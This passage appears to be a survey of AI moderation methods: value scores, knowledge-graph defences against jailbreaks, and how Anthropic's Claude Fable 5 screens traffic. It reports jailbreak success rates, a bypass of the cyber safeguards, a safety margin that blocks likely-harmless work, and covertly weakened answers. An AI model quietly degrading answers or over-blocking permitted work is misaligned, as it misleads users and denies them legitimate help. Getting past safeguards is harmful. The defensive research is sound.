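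To see whether values separate safe answers from unsafe ones, Yao and colleagues plotted 500 answers on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together. They report a clear boundary. Most safe answers supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, while unsafe answers usually opposed them. They also found that illegal activity was linked to security, and bias and toxicity to universalism.

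The map is encouraging, but the team did not choose weights or a blocking threshold, so they could not report how many harmful answers a filter would catch or how many safe ones it would block. All the questions were also meant to provoke harm, so the results don't show how the method would score the recipes, essays and code that make up much of a chatbot's ordinary work. By the time Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) published *Value FULCRA* at a conference, they had expanded the dataset to 20,000 answers and used the vectors to train models towards chosen values.

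A live filter would also need to produce the vectors with little computation. Yao and colleagues trained several smaller models to do this, and the best of them, based on Llama 2 7B, gave the right label 83.2% of the time on average. Its accuracy varied widely by value, from 96.3% for tradition and 94.4% for stimulation to 76.7% for conformity, 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence. Stimulation seldom comes up in these conversations, so a model can usually be right by answering "no connection". Three of the four values that best distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones were among the four that the model labeled least accurately.

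### Predicting the safety of whole models

Errors in individual labels matter less when researchers average over many answers, and two studies have used such averages to compare AI models. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, measured the values of 17 models in three steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into short statements that reveal a value, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
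2. Another model estimates the probability that a statement supports a value and the probability that it opposes it. The score is the difference between the two.
3. Averaging the scores for each value gives a profile of the model that wrote the answers.

The team then trained a simple classifier to predict from these profiles which models scored better on SALAD-Bench, a safety test. It was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% when the profiles came from questionnaires the models filled in. The sample was small, at 17 models, and the accuracy varied by about 14 percentage points either way depending on which models were in the training data. The 85.6% is also the best result from several theories of values. Schwartz's theory predicted safety less well than the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's set of cultural values, which includes long-term orientation.

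Schwartz's values describe people, so they may not be the best way to describe language models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, derived a set of values from text that models had written. They measured 33 models, each under 21 sets of instructions, and found five underlying factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. A linear formula turns each model's profile into a safety score s, and the probability that model i is safer than model j is:

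P(i safer than j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

For instance, a model with a score of 2 would have a 73% chance of being safer than a model with a score of 1. The predictions were right for 87% of pairs with the five factors, 81% with Schwartz's four groups and 74% with his ten values. The spread around these figures was between 9 and 16 percentage points, so the order is less certain than it looks. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality were associated with greater safety, and risk-taking and self-competence with less.

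Both studies predict how a whole model will perform on a safety test, not whether a provider should block a particular message. A company could use such predictions to choose between models. But a model with an excellent average score can still occasionally write a dangerous answer, and a filter has to catch that answer by judging it individually, without averaging over many answers. Ye and colleagues (2024) recommend their tool only for research, partly because the models it uses for measurement may be biased.

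### How reliably models recognise values

A filter has to identify the values in a single message, often a short one. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values. They asked language models to name the value each text expressed most clearly, plus two alternatives. Across the 20 models that reliably followed the required format, the first choice was right for 68.3% of texts, and the right value was among the three choices for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right on its first choice for 85.9%.

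Some of the errors may be reasonable readings, since two people labelling the same text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. But the researchers selected texts on which two other models agreed, which probably made the task easier than labelling ordinary messages.

About half of the errors were between neighbouring values, roughly twice the share expected from the models' general preference for certain labels. How much these errors matter to a filter depends on its weights. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but a provider would probably want to protect both, so the mistake might barely change the total. Mistaking security for power, its neighbour on the circle, is more serious. The models did this more than four times as often as expected, typically by treating protective action as domination. In the invented example, where power has no weight, attributing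 the −0.9 for security to power would lower the score for the text about the flatmate from 0.77 to 0.41, and the text would pass.

Accuracy drops further when a text may express several values or none. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), Yeste and Rosso trained a classifier on about 45,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, using the version of the theory with 19 values. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual values, was only 0.29. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general-purpose model given definitions of the values but not trained on the task, scored 0.24.

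These scores are low partly because about half of the sentences express no value and some values are very rare. Humility, for example, appears in 0.24% of sentences, but macro-F1 gives it as much weight as a common value. A provider interested only in security might therefore get better results than the average suggests, but political writing is quite different from a conversation with a chatbot.

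The values a sentence expresses may also depend on the text around it. In a companion study, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave models the surrounding document as well as the sentence. This raised the macro-F1 of trained classifiers by 2.5 to 3.8 points but did not consistently help large language models. Adding short definitions and explanations of the values to the input helped every type of model they tested. These results suggest that an output check that runs after each sentence should also receive the earlier conversation and a few definitions.

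The wording of those definitions matters too. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with people's and repeatedly revised the definitions the judge used. The final definition of stimulation, for example, excludes trying something new unless the goal is excitement or challenge. After these revisions, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.6, which is substantial but far from perfect. More capable models may not remove the remaining disagreement, because much of the difficulty probably comes from the values themselves. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier work in which language models agreed with the consensus of human labellers more often than individual labellers did.

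### VALOR, a filter for image prompts

The studies so far measure values without blocking anything. VALOR is a complete screening system, although it does not use Schwartz's values or produce a vector of scores. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, designed it for programs that turn written prompts into pictures. It runs four checks on each prompt:

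- The word check looks for terms on a blocklist.
- The meaning check compares the prompt with a list of unsafe phrases and flags it if the meaning is similar enough.
- The value check looks for combinations of things that may be acceptable separately, such as pole dancing and a funeral.
- The intention check looks for prohibitions, because image generators handle them badly. A prompt stating that naked running is forbidden may produce a picture of a naked runner.

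If any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt to remove the unsafe part while keeping what the user wanted. Another program then checks the finished picture. If it is still unsafe, VALOR adds a request for a respectful illustration style to the prompt and generates the picture again.

Zhao and colleagues describe the value check as covering social norms, legality and how pictures represent people. The version they set out in detail is fairly simple. For a prompt p, a list of sensitive places L and a list of inappropriate acts A, it flags the prompt if:

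max sim(p, place in L) > τ and max sim(p, act in A) > τ

Here, sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and τ is a threshold. The check can recognise a place or act described in different words, but people still have to write the lists. This makes it closer to an improved word list than to a general measure of human values.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on 412 prompts about behaviour in places such as mosques, memorials and schools. They report accuracy between 88.2% and 98.7% across 16 combinations of language models and image generators. The system wrongly flagged at most 6.6% of acceptable prompts but missed up to 19.8% of unacceptable ones, and it missed the most when it used the smallest language model. VALOR would probably do worse on other kinds of norms, because the researchers built both the filter and the test around the same idea of unsuitable behaviour in sensitive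 places.

They also removed the checks one at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version of VALOR | Acceptable prompts wrongly flagged | Unacceptable prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Without the word check | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Without the meaning check | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| Without the value check | 8.5% | 12.7% |

Removing the value check made surprisingly little difference on a test designed for value violations. The meaning check prevented more misses than the value check did. The value check's small benefit is also uncertain, because the same pair of models wrongly flagged 0% of acceptable prompts in the main results but 6.5% in this comparison.

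VALOR performed well against more conventional harms. On prompts likely to produce sexual images, it raised the share of safe pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 67.9% to 92.7%. The language model added between about 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. The share of safe pictures is less informative for social norms. Without any filter, between 84.9% and 90.8% of each generator's pictures from the 412 prompts were already rated safe, although the team had labelled about 63% of those prompts unsafe. The program that rated the pictures was evidently detecting something other than violations of social norms.

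### The case for and against value scores

None of these studies reports results from a live service that uses value scores to block messages, and it is unclear whether any provider has published such results. The live results in the previous section came from classifiers trained on written rules, so the arguments for value scores are about what the scores could add to those classifiers.

Scoring text on separate values may give reviewers a readable reason for each decision. A vector of value scores shows which values pushed the total over the threshold, whereas a single harm score of 0.97 does not explain why the text was flagged. If a service keeps flagging crime fiction for opposing security, its developers can see the pattern and correct it. However, the explanation is only as reliable as the labels, and in Yao and colleagues' tests the labels were least reliable for some of the values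 that mattered most. Guard models that write out their reasoning offer a similar benefit, but their explanations also need checking.

Value scores might also cover harms that no one thought to list. Yao and colleagues give the example of workplace manipulation, which was not a category in the safety datasets they examined. They could still describe an instance of it by the values it opposed. This is an advantage over a fixed list of topics, but one example doesn't show how often the method would catch an unfamiliar harm. A broad written rule can also cover cases that its writers did not foresee.

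Cultural differences make the weights hard to choose. People in different countries may recognise the same ten values and still disagree about whether conformity should count for more than self-direction. Yao and colleagues see this as a reason to use value scores, because a provider could set different weights for different populations, based on surveys. Weights for a whole country would still hide differences between the people in it. *PluriHarms* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to predict how harmful a particular person would find a prompt, given a list of that person's values. A public service that applies one threshold to everyone would have to decide whose priorities to use.

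The most serious objection is that a dangerous request may express no objectionable value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier, built to personalise advice, is meant to give purely factual or mechanical requests a score of zero on every value. Someone could ask for help with one step in making a weapon as a purely factual question. The weighted sum would then be zero whatever weights the provider chose, so any threshold low enough to catch the request would also block every other neutral question. Scoring the likely consequences of an answer could help, but the classifier would then need to know what the substances and procedures in the answer can do.

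## Knowledge graphs as an aid to screening

A knowledge graph can supply some of the facts about substances and procedures that a classifier lacks. Researchers have used graphs and similar data stores to attach warnings to requests, to combine scores for related kinds of harm, and to give a model reliable material for answering risky questions. The teams that built these systems reported all of the main results.

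### Triples and graphs

A triple records one fact as two things and the relation between them. Someone who wants to descale a kettle could use these:

- (vinegar, contains, acetic acid)
- (acetic acid, dissolves, limescale)
- (kettle, collects, limescale)

Triples that mention the same thing join into a graph. A program can start from "kettle" and follow the links through limescale and acetic acid to vinegar. It can then suggest vinegar for cleaning a kettle, although no single triple contains that advice.

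The household-chemicals company from the earlier examples could use the same mechanism in a filter. Suppose it stores (BrightSink, contains, bleach), where BrightSink is an invented product, and (bleach, must not be mixed with, vinegar). A customer asks whether to use BrightSink and vinegar together on a stained sink. The wording doesn't suggest danger, and a classifier that hasn't encountered the brand name has little evidence of any, but the two stored facts together identify the hazard. Another part of the system must still decide whether to refuse or, as seems sensible here, answer with a warning.

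Users rarely type the exact names in a graph, so most systems match by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A result close to 1 indicates a close match.

Triples are better suited to simple facts than to rules with several conditions. According to *MemeLogos* (2026), which presents a detector of harmful memes, splitting such a rule into triples can break up its meaning. The detector's graph instead keeps each rule whole, attaches the cases that support it, and links similar rules that lead to opposite verdicts.

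### Turning a match into a warning

In *KG-DF*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a graph to warn a chatbot about jailbreak attempts. Half of the graph covers safety, in 16 categories such as economic harm and privacy violation. The other half covers general knowledge, in 15 categories such as medicine and daily life. Every category has eight branches. Those for economic harm include tax fraud and false advertising. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences about each branch and then extracted triples from them. The team prompted it for 200 sentences per branch, which would make nearly 50,000 in total. They analyze how evenly the graph covers the branches, but not how many of the triples are true.

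When a request arrives, the system works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the key terms.
2. An embedding model converts the terms into numbers, and the program finds the closest triples in the graph.
3. The program adds these triples to the request as a warning.
4. The chatbot puts the warning into a sentence, then decides whether the request conflicts with it. It refuses if so, and otherwise answers.

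KG-DF therefore warns the chatbot but does not block anything. The chatbot still receives every request and may not act on the warning, so a provider that wanted to block requests reliably would need a separate check.

Liu and colleagues tested five chatbots with automated jailbreaks, using three methods on the open models and two on the GPT models. They also tested a simpler defence called Self-Reminder, which only instructs the model to follow safety guidelines. The attack columns below give the success rate of whichever method worked best.

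| Chatbot | Attack success, no defence | With Self-Reminder | With KG-DF | Harmless requests KG-DF wrongly flagged | Answer quality, without → with KG-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 76% → 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 12% | 0% | 8% | 79% → 89% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 36% | 28% | 2% | 5% | 83% → 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 81% → 86% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 82% → 89% |

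The improvement in answer quality is unusual for a defence. Self-Reminder, for example, lowered the quality of every chatbot's answers by 3 to 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the general half of the graph, which gives the model relevant facts for harmless questions. But they measured quality on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, so the scores are weak evidence of how the graph affects essays or computer code. All five chatbots are also several years old, and newer ones may improve less.

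It is harder to tell how much of the protection comes from the graph. For most of the chatbots, a simple reminder produced the larger part of the reduction. The result also depended on how the chatbot used the warning. When the program only placed the triple next to the request, 13% of attacks succeeded, but when the chatbot first had to restate the warning and make a decision, none did. Repeating this test with an irrelevant triple would help separate the effect of the graph from that of the instruction to stop and think.

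In the first step, the program may extract the wrong terms. Terms from a standard method based on word frequencies were only 37% similar in meaning to the original request, compared with 88% for terms from GPT-3.5. With the word-frequency method, attacks succeeded 9% of the time instead of never.

When the graph has a gap, the search still returns the best match, because the published formula sets no minimum similarity. In one of the team's examples, a request about infiltrating a government agency retrieved a triple about the illegality of hacking a corporate network, which was close enough to be useful. But a request involving a new kind of danger might retrieve a triple about something harmless, and a harmless question might retrieve an alarming one.

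Added text can also change the verdict of a separate guard model that reads the expanded request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. Five guard models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. KG-DF adds short triples, which may be less disruptive, but a provider should test its guard model on requests in the form the guard will receive.

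The extra steps also take time. In a test on open models, KG-DF took an average of 7.1 seconds per request, compared with 2.5 seconds for Self-Reminder. Users would notice the delay in a chatbot that normally starts answering at once.

### Reasoning over categories of harm

The knowledge graph in *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) links categories of harm instead of facts about the world. Kang and Li designed it because ordinary guard models score categories such as self-harm and violence separately and make little use of the connections between them. In their system, several existing guard models first score a text on each category and on whether it is unsafe overall. A set of rules then adjusts the overall score.

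The system has 52 rules of two types. The 35 direct rules link a category to the final verdict, for example "self-harm implies unsafe". The 17 indirect rules link categories to each other, for example "weapon use implies violence". Each rule has a weight that reflects how much it should count.

A Markov logic network combines the scores with the rules. It considers every possible combination of true and false answers, called a world, and gives each world a value F:

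F(world) = (product of the probabilities of its answers) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys)

The first part measures how well the world fits the guard models' scores. The second part raises the value of worlds that obey the rules. The final probability is the share of the total value that belongs to worlds in which the text is unsafe:

P(unsafe) = (sum of F over worlds where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of F over all worlds)

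Suppose a text scores 0.6 for the category "poisoning" and 0.4 for "unsafe", and the only rule is "poisoning implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. The rule is false only in the world where the text is about poisoning but safe. The value of every other world is multiplied by e², or about 7.39.

| Poisoning? | Unsafe? | Product of probabilities | Obeys the rule? | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes | 1.773 |
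| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes | 1.182 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No | 0.360 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Yes | 1.773 |

P(unsafe) = (1.182 + 1.773) / (1.773 + 1.182 + 0.360 + 1.773) ≈ 0.58

The rule raises the unsafe probability from 0.40 to 0.58, above a threshold of 0.5. With a poisoning score of 0.1, the same rule would raise it only to 0.42. However large the rule's weight, the probability in the original example cannot exceed 0.625, because worlds without poisoning also satisfy the rule.

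Several moderate scores can add up in the same way. In Kang and Li's example, a text about a distressed person scores between 0.32 and 0.48 on three categories and the overall verdict, and the network raises the probability that the text is unsafe to 0.63.

The number of worlds doubles with each new category, so twenty categories and one verdict make about 2.1 million worlds. Kang and Li therefore built a second version, a probabilistic circuit, which puts closely related categories into groups and handles one group at a time. With four groups of five categories, and the verdict added to each group, there would be only 4 × 2⁶ = 256 worlds. The circuit reduced the average reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds with no loss of average accuracy. In total, it took 1.35 seconds per text, compared with 1.34 for the same guard models without rules, so nearly all the delay comes from running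 the guard models.

#### What the rules contribute

Kang and Li measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier is across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. In the revised version of the paper, Kang and Li (2025) report that R2-Guard averaged 0.882 over six test sets. Llama Guard alone scored 0.772, but R2-Guard uses Llama Guard as one of several parts, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the value of the rules.

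A fairer comparison uses the same guard models and takes the highest category score as the verdict. Adding only the direct rules raised the average score from 0.833 to 0.841, and adding both types raised it to 0.882. Most of the gain therefore appeared once the system could use the links between categories. With only the indirect rules, the score fell to 0.436, because none of those rules includes the final verdict.

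The average gain of 0.049 depends heavily on one test set. On TwinSafety, which Kang and Li created from pairs of similar safe and unsafe texts, the rules raised the score from 0.642 to 0.780. The average gain over the other five sets is about 0.031. Aegis, a single guard model with no rules, already scored 0.773 on TwinSafety, so the rules may mostly have recovered performance lost by taking the highest score from several models.

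#### When a rule is wrong

Suppose the company applies the rule "poisoning implies unsafe" to the crime novel from the previous section. The guard models correctly give the scene a high poisoning score of 0.95 and a low unsafe score of 0.2. With a weight of 2, the rule raises the unsafe probability to 0.58, and the filter blocks the novel.

Some of the published rules are also debatable. Under one rule, a text that expresses an intent to self-harm cannot also be a request for instructions, although a person in distress might well write a text that is both. The weights soften such mistakes, since a world that breaks a rule can still keep some of its value. Developers can learn the weights from labelled texts or from simulated scores. The simulation labels a text unsafe whenever any category scores above 0.5, so the system would not learn from it that poisoning in fiction is often harmless.

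Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Kang and Li added four categories one after another without retraining the whole system, but each new category needs a model that can score it. Rules also can't correct scores that are all too low. R2-Guard flagged every request in a set of harmful ones, but only about 58% after one automated method reworded them and about 37% after another. Some of the reworded requests may have been less harmful.

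### Answering risky questions from a trusted store

A provider may not want to refuse every sensitive question. DeepKnown-Guard, from the company Beijing Caizhi Tech, sorts questions by risk and answers some of the risky ones from a store of official documents. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepKnown-Guard*, describe four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
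| Safe | Legal, with a settled answer | What do I need to apply for a patent? | The chatbot answers normally |
| Unsafe | Illegal, malicious or severely biased | My new car shakes at 190 km/h. Can I return it? | Refusal if the subject is sensitive, otherwise an answer from the store |
| Conditionally safe | Sensitive, or based on a false premise | What did a named official achieve in office? | An answer once a condition is met, such as an identity check or a corrected premise |
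| Focused attention | Disputed or historically sensitive | What good and bad effects did the Opium Wars have on China's progress? | A person answers, or the system uses the store |

The car question shows why a refusal isn't always the best response to an "unsafe" request. The driver was presumably speeding, but consumer law may still give them a right to return the car. An answer based on that law could be useful without encouraging anyone to drive at 190 km/h.

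The system first uses a classifier with 9 billion parameters, trained on 17,000 questions labelled by people. If a question needs the document store, a search finds relevant documents and a second model writes an answer based strictly on them, which is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. The company adds new policies and announcements from government websites every day. Li and colleagues describe a searchable collection of documents, which need not be a knowledge graph. A graph could make it easier to trace how one regulation amends another, but their results are not evidence for that.

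The classifier recognised 99.5% of risky questions (99.3% according to the paper's abstract), compared with 92.5% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model of similar size. All 4,100 questions in this test were risky, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%, and the false positive rate can't be calculated from the result.

The test also combines the three riskier levels into one. Li and colleagues discuss a question about a 14-year-old whose employer withholds wages. They say it belongs in the "conditionally safe" level, then describe their system's verdict of "unsafe" as correct. Because the test only separates risky from safe, it counts this mistake as a success, but the mistake could lead the service to refuse help to an exploited child. Separate accuracy figures for each of the four levels would be more informative.

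Li and colleagues scored complete answers by giving 2 points for a safe and helpful answer, 1 for a simple refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer, then dividing the total by the maximum possible. On public questions, DeepKnown-Guard scored 99.2% in English and 99.4% in Chinese. The comparison model, TinyR1-Safety-8B, scored 94.3% and 95.5%.

The widest gap, 99% against 74%, comes from the company's proprietary set of 100 high-risk Chinese questions. The abstract reports the 99% as 100%. The company chose these questions and also trained the model that graded the answers, so the result needs independent confirmation. The grading rules also count an answer as unsafe if it is inconsistent with "mainstream values". A high score therefore partly measures agreement with the norms the company applies in China, and the system might do worse under another country's rules.

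A trusted store helps only if it contains the right document and the search finds it. Even with daily updates, an answer can be out of date for several hours after a law changes, and the search may find nothing relevant to a question outside government policy. The search and the second model also add work to each answer, but Li and colleagues don't report how long they take.

Even with the right document, the model may write something the document doesn't support. Li and colleagues claim that their system eliminates invented information, but they measured recall and safety, not factual accuracy. A further check could compare each answer with the store. *KG-Guard* (2026) presents such a detector for answers drawn from knowledge graphs. Its F1 scores on three test sets were between 82.0% and 87.4%, so a noticeable share of its verdicts were still wrong even though the facts were already in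 a graph.

### The same model with and without help

To find out whether a knowledge graph is worth adding to a filter, researchers need to compare the filter with the same model working without the graph. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, made this comparison for hateful posts on social media. Their system, MetaTox, uses a graph of triples that a language model extracted from posts already labelled toxic. Five people checked samples from three versions of the graph and judged 82% to 89% of the triples correct.

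MetaTox looks for the people, groups and ideas mentioned in a new post, finds the shortest paths between them in the graph, and gives the most relevant triples to a language model, which makes the decision. On a collection called HateXplain, the results for one 14-billion-parameter model were:

| Version | Accuracy | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 71.0% | 66.6% |
| With similar posts retrieved as text | 73.1% | 48.7% |
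| With triples from the graph | 73.4% | 32.1% |

The graph halved the false positive rate, but accuracy rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Unless harmless posts made up less than about 7% of the test, the system must also have missed more toxic posts than it did without the graph. One likely reason is that the instructions tell the model to lean towards "not toxic" when the search finds no related triples. This protects harmless posts, but it can also let a toxic post through when the graph lacks the relevant triples. The graph helped more on a second collection, of indirectly worded hate, where it raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.7%.

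When trained on similar posts, BERT, a much smaller model, beat MetaTox. Trained on HateXplain, BERT reached 78.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 24.9% of harmless posts. When the training posts came from a different collection, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, while MetaTox, with a graph built from that collection, stayed at 73.3%. A graph therefore seems most useful when a service screens unfamiliar material and has few suitable training examples.

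Knowledge graphs are also easy to update, but a system doesn't need a graph to have this advantage. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system from Meta that looks up entries in a retrieval library. Developers can fix a mistake immediately by changing the library, without retraining the model, and accuracy improved as the library grew.

The closest comparison from 2026, *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests logical rules instead of a graph. A language model reads a request and a draft answer and estimates the probability that each of 16 statements is true, such as "the request is harmful" or "the model refused". A logic program then applies the rules. If it finds that the draft probably gives harmful help, the chatbot must refuse the request or rewrite the draft. *PL-Guard* compared this method with a judge that reviews the draft without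 separate rules. Both used the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, and another language model graded the final answers.

| System | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Harmless requests refused or restricted (of 250) | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 5 | 12 s |
| Written policy added to the prompt | 0 | 83 | 15 s |
| Judge without separate rules | 12 | 13 | 33 s |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 | 30 s |

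PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but also restricted 23 more harmless requests. Chatterji and colleagues consider harmful answers the more serious error, which favours PL-Guard. But each system ran at only one setting, so a stricter judge might have matched these results. As with value scores, the main advantage may be that developers can trace a refusal to its cause. Adding detail to the rules by increasing the number of statements from 4 to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but 24 statements did no better than 16.

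Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with a judge that follows instructions, not with a guard model trained for the task. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) suggests that a trained model would be harder to beat. With the same base model, training a guard to give its verdict directly worked as well as an established method that trains it to write out its reasoning first. That experiment didn't involve graphs or logic programs, but it shows that extra steps don't necessarily make a filter more accurate. A convincing test of a graph would compare it with a guard model of the same size, trained on the examples the developers used to build the graph.

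## How two companies screen live traffic

Anthropic and OpenAI both screen live traffic with trained classifiers and written policies, and both have published details of what happens when a check flags something. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can pause partway through an answer while a second check examines it. Most of the evidence on how well these systems work comes from the companies themselves.

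### Fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers.

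At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. It reported that these switches occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That looks much worse than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier system flagged in its trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a session can contain many requests, and a single flag puts the whole session in the 5%. Suppose a session has 20 requests and the classifiers flag each one independently with a probability of 0.25%. The share of sessions with at least one flag is:

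1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Fable 5's classifiers also cover more topics. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, but at launch the new classifiers triggered a fallback for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it made the change because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research that doesn't mention weapons, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

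In early tests of the cyber classifiers, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the system complied with none. A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

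### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A simple calculation shows why a provider might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful request through, and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when:

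p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Rearranging gives the threshold above which the provider should block:

η = C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a mistaken block, the threshold is 1 / 100, or 0.01, so the provider should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. A fallback lowers the threshold further, because a mistaken block does less harm when the user still gets an answer. If the fallback cuts that harm to a quarter, the threshold becomes 0.25 / 99.25, or about 0.0025. These numbers are invented, and a real classifier's scores may not be accurate probabilities, but the calculation shows how a fallback can encourage a provider to block more.

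The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a person who gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and considers it much less serious than a universal jailbreak or one that unlocks a specific harmful behaviour.

### Complaints and hidden limits

On launch day, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate science and security work might go to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

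The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. *Claude Fable 5*, an assessment by the security company CovertSwarm, points out that an office worker would barely notice fallbacks in 5% of sessions, but for people in security "that 5% is the job". Suppose 60 of 1,000 sessions involve security work. If 45 of those fall back, along with 5 of the other 940, the overall rate is 5%, but the rate is 75% for security sessions and about 0.5% for the rest. Anthropic's launch announcement gives no breakdown by profession, so the real difference is unknown.

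A separate restriction caused more anger because users couldn't see it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which sets out its safety tests, described limits on requests about developing advanced AI. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

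Users who see a notice about a fallback can rephrase an innocent question, use another service or report the mistake. If the limit is hidden, they may trust a deliberately weakened answer, and mistaken flags become much harder for outsiders to count.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing research access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, argued that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting others' use of it, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, warned that the limits would slow research on diseases such as cancer.

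The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and told Goldman that it would make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the secrecy but kept the restriction that Howard and Neyshabur objected to.

### The June suspension and the new cyber classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

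In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it reports blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is the recall rate for one known technique that the classifier was specifically trained to stop, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

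Anthropic considered the original bypass minor. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws, and concluded that the technique had only reached work inside the safety margin. But Anthropic both set that margin and judged how serious the breach was. It reports some outside support for its safeguards, saying that government researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extremely strong.

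Fallback protects most when the stronger model can do something dangerous that the weaker one can't. Requests blocked on Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models found to be able to do the same work. For requests like these, the block might make little difference to a user or an attacker, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request.

The suspension showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily people could find the technique.

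### The August rewrite for biology

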